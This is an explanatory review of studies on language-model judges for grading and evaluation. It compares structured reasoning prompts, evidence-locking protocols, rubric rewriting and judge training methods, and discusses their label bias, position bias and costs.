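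A small classifier produced most of the scores directly from the language model's internal representation of the essay. The language model wrote the explanations separately, and the system used the model's own score only when the classifier had low confidence. For most essays, therefore, the explanation played no part in producing the score that the graders saw. The experienced teachers still rated the explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness. This rating is not evidence that the explanations were faithful to how the scores were produced, because an explanation can help a teacher notice a weakness in an essay even if it had nothing to do with the score.

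The teachers gave the confidence figures a slightly higher rating of 4.8 and praised them for flagging essays that needed a closer look. On the low-confidence essays, agreement with the official scores was 0.68 for the experienced teachers, 0.57 for the trainees and 0.55 for the language model's explained scores. Xiao and colleagues recommend leaving the routine essays to the model and sending these harder ones to people. They acknowledge that they did not establish when unreliable feedback would mislead a grader. A researcher could test this by attaching fluent explanations to some deliberately wrong scores and counting how often graders adopt those scores.

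## Which ways of structuring the reasoning work better?

Unlike a plain CoT prompt, which leaves the content of the reasoning open, a structured prompt specifies which criteria the judge examines and what evidence it records before scoring. Structure has helped most when the criteria came from people who had marked similar work and the judge could still see the original text while scoring. Requiring judges to score from their notes alone made small models resistant to misleading labels but reduced stronger models' agreement with people.

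Take the dough answer, which has all the right terms but reverses cause and effect. A structured prompt could make the judge fill in this record first:

| Link in the reference answer | Student's words | Same direction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yeast ferments sugar, which releases carbon dioxide | "the carbon dioxide makes the yeast ferment the sugar" | No |
| Carbon dioxide makes the dough expand | "The dough expands, which releases carbon dioxide" | No |

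Under the rubric, this record leads to a score of 1. With free reasoning, the judge might never have compared the directions. Locking the evidence stops the judge from revising the record once it starts scoring.

### Proof before preference

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether such a lock protects a judge from irrelevant labels. They built a new dataset of 1,000 summaries, on subjects from business to mathematics, to avoid material the judges had seen in training. Most of their tests used pairs of summaries that one language model had written as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one found no clear winner in 94 and the other in 92, so a good judge should usually call a tie.

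Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the pairs of summaries under five conditions. The blind condition had no labels. In the standard condition, summary 1 was labelled as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of a traditional program that extracts sentences. In the other three, the researchers swapped these labels, replaced them with meaningless badges that looked credible, or revealed the standard labels after the judge had given a verdict under the swapped ones.

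Tapwal and colleagues compared three protocols. In the direct protocol, they asked the judge for a verdict (summary 1, summary 2 or a tie) and a brief explanation. In the criteria protocol, they also told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. They call the criteria protocol structured chain-of-thought, but their published prompt requests the verdict before the explanation. The five judges have no built-in reasoning, so with that prompt they would write nothing before giving a verdict.

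Proof-Before-Preference, the researchers' own protocol, has three steps. The judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only those notes. Finally, it combines the scores, ranks the summaries and justifies the ranking from the notes.

The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons, first with no labels, then with standard labels and then with inverted labels.

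| Judge | Direct verdict | Set criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 → 800 | 97 → 680 → 683 | 34 → 39 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 → 760 | 110 → 660 → 645 | 37 → 42 → 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 → 898 | 93 → 90 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 → 750 | 168 → 867 → 861 | 58 → 68 → 65 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 → 820 | 50 → 51 → 50 |

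The direct judges never called a tie. With set criteria, judges called ties on 71 to 84% of blind pairs, but most of those ties disappeared when labels were present. With Proof-Before-Preference, they called ties on 82 to 94% of blind pairs, which is close to the human rate. No label or badge changed the count for either summary by more than 10 in 1,000.

Tapwal and colleagues conclude that judges are more susceptible to labels when they use set criteria than when they give a direct verdict. With the standard labels, Gemma chose summary 1 in 583 more cases when using set criteria and in 460 more when giving a direct verdict. But the direct judge had already chosen summary 1 in 540 cases without labels, so 460 was the largest increase possible.

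The results with inverted labels are harder to explain. If the judges favoured the language-model label, moving it to summary 2 should have moved their choices there, yet the counts still favour summary 1. Either any label pushed the judges towards summary 1, or the counts follow the label instead of the text. Only the second explanation fits the claim that the judges deferred to the label. Proof-Before-Preference was the most stable protocol under either explanation.

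Proof-Before-Preference was also the least affected by cues in the text itself. When the researchers padded one summary or gave it a more confident tone, its share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the direct protocol, 8 to 14 with set criteria and at most 2 with Proof-Before-Preference. When they replaced the inverted labels with the standard ones, judges changed 5 to 22% of their verdicts with Proof-Before-Preference and 76 to 85% with the other protocols.

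Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only pairs of summaries and report no confidence intervals, variation between random seeds or measured costs. Another problem is that a judge calling every pair a tie would look perfectly stable. Ties were usually right for these paraphrases, but a useful judge must also find the better text when there is one. When the researchers compared language-model summaries with much weaker extracted ones, the judges preferred the language-model summaries at least 97% of the time, but the researchers don't state which protocol they used.

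### When notes replace the text

In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) measured how closely 24,000 judgements by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, across three datasets, agreed with human preferences. One prompt had the judge extract evidence and give its verdict in a single call. In the locked version, the judge recorded the evidence in one call and chose the better answer in another, using only that record.

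Compared with the single structured call, locking the evidence lowered agreement with people by 4 to 6 percentage points and raised inconsistency when the answer order changed by 8 to 10 points. A three-call version that locked evidence pointwise also did worse. The single structured call performed much like ordinary judging, so requesting evidence did little harm but brought no clear gain.

These results are compatible with those of Tapwal and colleagues, who measured stability on near-identical texts, not agreement with human preferences on pairs that differed in quality. Their published prompt also forbids new evidence but keeps both summaries in the judge's input, whereas Singh's final call had only the notes. Notes can omit the detail that makes one answer better, so the two answers look more alike, and judges tend to be less consistent when answers are close in quality.

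Singh recommends keeping the recorded evidence for audits but showing the judge the original answers when it decides. A simpler remedy for author labels is to delete them from the prompt. A lock is more useful against length and tone, which are harder to remove.

### Extracting what the rubric asks for

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also splits the work into two calls, but the scoring call receives the student's answer along with the notes from the first call. One of its science rubrics gives 3 marks for a valid conclusion and two improvements to the investigation, 2 for a valid conclusion and one improvement or for two improvements alone, and 1 for a valid conclusion or one improvement alone. The first call records whether there is a valid conclusion, then lists and counts the improvements. The scoring call gives a mark based on this record, the question, the rubric and the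 answer.

The researchers tested AutoSCORE on 6,656 school answers and essays. The table shows agreement with human scorers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, for direct scoring (before the arrow) and AutoSCORE (after it).

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science answers | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.26 |
| Biology answers | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
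| English answers | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.35 → 0.45 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.19 |

The extra step raised agreement in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all six on English answers and essays, where the rubrics have four or five components. It lowered agreement for both Llama models with the biology rubric, which mostly requires counting key elements.

Wang, Ding and colleagues stress relative gains, such as 74% for the smallest model on science answers, but that model's kappa was still only 0.26. They also write that GPT-4o's exact accuracy on essays rose by 26.9%, but their table shows it fell from 28.0% to 26.9%.

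Two annotators checked the extraction step on 258 science answers. It was right about the conclusion in 90% of them but counted improvements to the experimental design correctly in only 72%. One missed improvement can lose the student a mark. The scoring call also receives the student's answer, so it may be able to correct extraction errors, which Singh's final call could not do.

The direct-scoring prompt contained the same rubric as AutoSCORE, which avoids the main ambiguity in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the rubric and reasoning were added together. However, the study did not compare AutoSCORE with free reasoning before the score, and none of the three models is a reasoning model. The gains could come from writing anything relevant first, rather than from recording components specifically.

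### Rewriting the guidelines from human scores

AutoSCORE uses the rubric as written, but many rubrics are vague. One guideline for rating story complexity describes a 3 as having "some complexity" but lacking depth "in certain areas". In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used existing human scores to make such guidelines more specific.

The researchers began by guessing at the reasoning behind each human score. A reasoning model rated each text 16 times, and they kept the first trace that ended in the same score as the human's. A model then summarised the kept traces into a step-by-step procedure. To rewrite the description of each score level, the researchers extracted short criticisms from the traces, grouped similar ones and had a model base the new wording on the most typical. In the new story guideline, the judge looks for characters, events, themes and setting,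 then checks how well they are developed and connected.

Four judges from different companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, used both the old and new guidelines. The table shows the results for traces from DeepSeek-R1. Kendall's tau, averaged over the four judges, measures their agreement with people, and an intraclass correlation measures their agreement with each other.

| What the judges rated | Agreement with people | Agreement among judges |
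| --- | --- | --- |
| Story complexity | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.61 → 0.70 |
| Story engagement | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| School essays | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| Fluency of summaries | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.35 → 0.40 |
| Chinese–English translations | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.63 → 0.67 |
| Correctness of chatbot answers | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.65 |
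| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.37 → 0.39 | 0.62 → 0.64 |

The judges' agreement with people rose on every task, though often only slightly. On story engagement, they agreed more with people but less with one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old guideline had biased all four judges in the same way. With traces from another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average gain was smaller (0.025 compared with 0.045), and agreement on story complexity fell.

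Passing the filter is weak evidence that a trace resembles the human raters' reasoning, because a model that chose one of five scores at random would match the human score at least once in 16 attempts for 97% of texts (1 − 0.8^16). The gains don't seem to depend on such a resemblance. Guidelines built from explanations that a model wrote after seeing the human score worked equally well for chatbot correctness, though less well for stories. Both the traces and the explanations add information about which features go with which human scores.

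Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the traces, which raised its average tau from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on scores alone left it at 0.191. The comparison is imperfect because they trained a separate model for each task on the traces, but apparently a single model for all tasks on scores alone. On story engagement, training on the traces lowered tau from 0.275 to 0.048.

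### Training a judge to plan

Developers can also train a judge to reason in ways that lead to correct verdicts. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, a judge that writes an evaluation plan, carries it out and then chooses between two answers. The training plans came from a model that was given only the question, so neither answer could influence the criteria. In use, however, the trained judge has both answers in its input while it plans, so they may influence its criteria.

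The training data contained about 22,000 pairs of answers, built so that one was better than the other. The worse answer responded to a slightly altered instruction in the case of general questions, and reached the wrong result in the case of maths problems. The model wrote five plans per pair and carried out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order. Training then made the model more likely to produce reasoning that ended in the correct verdict and less likely to produce reasoning that ended in the wrong one.

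This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on RewardBench from 84.0% to 93.9%. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style, accuracy in both answer orders rose from 63.3% to 81.1%, one of the larger improvements on a test of surface bias. But the same judge gained only 0.6 points on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

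Some of the gain comes from training itself. In a smaller experiment on 2,500 maths problems, Saha and colleagues trained one version of the model to give only a verdict and another to plan and reason as well. The model scored 84.0% on RewardBench before training. The verdict-only version scored 86.2% and the reasoning version 90.5%, so reasoning accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

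After the first stage of training, judges that chose their own form of plan scored 86.8%, compared with 84.8% for judges that planned with verification questions and 83.9% for those that planned with lists of criteria. Fixed lists may work better for marking exams than for these mixed chat and maths questions, because an examiner has already decided what earns marks.

### Rewarding the verdict

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on the same pairs with reinforcement learning. The judge writes its reasoning and receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. A stricter variant gives the reward only if the judge is correct in both answer orders. They also trained a pointwise judge, which is rewarded when it gives the better answer the higher score.

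The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions with checkable answers. For the pointwise judges, the last column counts equal scores instead of reversals. A judge that guessed independently in each order would be right in both 25% of the time.

| Judge | Right in both orders (%) | Reversals or ties (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise, prompted | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Pairwise, rewarded for each correct verdict | 39.1 | 36.8 |
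| Pairwise, rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Pointwise, prompted | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8 | 9.4 |

The stricter reward made verdicts more consistent, but it did not improve accuracy when the answers were shown in a single order (58.4% against 59.2%). Prompting the untrained model to score each answer separately worked nearly as well as the best pairwise training. The choice of format can therefore affect position bias as much as training the judge to reason does.

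Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on questions with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on real human preferences. Thinking modes likewise showed their clearest benefits on maths and code. The smaller judge gained about four points on both kinds of task.

*J4R* (2025) reports that judges trained with reinforcement learning still behave as if guessing on difficult pairs of answers, and switch their choice when the answers change places. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that judges trained to use tools as well as reason outperformed judges that only reason by up to 7.7%. A tool can supply a fact or calculation that the judge might get wrong through further reasoning alone.

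### Teaching the judge what a score means

Ordinary training treats a score as just another word. If the correct score is 1, the penalty depends only on the probability that the judge gives to 1. It is the same whether the other half of the probability goes to 2 or to 5. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, add a squared-error penalty on the judge's probability-weighted mean:

loss = (Σ_y p(y | text, r) × y − y*)² − log p(r, y* | text)

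Here y* is the correct score, r is the written reasoning and y runs over the possible scores. With half the probability on 1 and half on 2, the mean is 1.5 and the squared error is 0.25. With half on 1 and half on 5, the mean is 3 and the squared error is 4.

The table gives the average correlation with the reference scores on four benchmarks, for judges trained from Mistral-7B.

| Training | No reasoning | Reasoning first |
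| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, most likely score | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Squared error, mean score | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Reasoning added 0.069 with ordinary training, but only 0.027 when the judge was trained with the new penalty, which taught it to treat scores as numbers. A judge trained with the penalty outperformed an ordinary one that reasoned, even without reasoning itself. Part of this advantage comes from using the mean score, which also improved direct scoring in experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi.

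Reasoning helped only after a second round of training. Chiang and colleagues first trained the judge on reasoning written by GPT-4. On the training texts, its typical error was 0.12 points when it scored from GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 from its own. They then went back to the original model and trained it on the first judge's reasoning, which raised the correlation from 0.556 to 0.650. Without this second round, the reasoning judge did worse than the judge with the squared-error penalty and no reasoning.

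GPT-4 also supplied the training scores, so the judge learned GPT-4's standard. EvalPlanner and J1 avoid this by training on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, but their method of constructing such pairs suits general instructions and maths problems. For a medical or legal judge, experts would probably have to supply the verdicts.

### Calls and tokens

Few of these experiments report the resources they used in a comparable form. The table lists what a developer would need for one judgement and notes one-off preparation separately.

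| Method | Calls | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Notes, scores and ranking in sequence | Not measured |
| Singh's evidence lock | 2, or 3 for the pointwise version | Agreement fell despite the extra calls |
| AutoSCORE | 2 | Slower for all three models |
| Rewritten guidelines | 1 | 16 traces per human-scored text, in advance |
| J1, pairwise | 1 | About 500 tokens of reasoning |
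| J1, pointwise | 1 per answer | 300 to 400 tokens of reasoning |

J1 uses 600 to 800 tokens to score two answers separately, compared with about 1,000 for a pairwise judgement in both orders. Separate scoring was also more accurate for the small judge. A majority vote over 32 pairwise judgements would use about 16,000 tokens, and it improved overall accuracy by 1.5 points for the small judge and 0.8 for the large one.

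Rewritten guidelines are a good option for a school or clinic that already has human scores. The extra reasoning happens only once, and scoring each new text still takes a single model call, with a somewhat longer prompt.

### A complete record can still be wrong

Suppose the form for the dough answer had entries for whether the student mentions yeast, sugar, fermentation, carbon dioxide and expansion. The judge could support every entry with an exact quotation, lock the record and award 3 marks. The form would enforce the keyword bias it was meant to prevent, because it has no entry for whether the student explains cause and effect.

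Even when a form includes the right question, such as whether each snack is safe for the kidney patient, the judge may also lack the knowledge to answer it. Dividing the score into more criteria can't supply the missing fact, but a reference answer can, much as a correct solution can help with a proof.

The judge may also select evidence to fit its initial assessment. If the student's vocabulary biases that assessment, the judge could quote only "releases carbon dioxide" as proof that the student understands fermentation. The quotation is accurate, but it omits "The dough expands, which", the words that show the student has reversed cause and effect. A scoring call that sees only the judge's notes can't recover the missing words.

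An author label can also influence which quotations the judge selects, if the label is visible while the judge takes notes. A tester can check for this by collecting notes on the same answer under two different labels and comparing the quotations. Software can confirm that each quotation appears in the answer, but finding what the judge left out requires rereading the answer.
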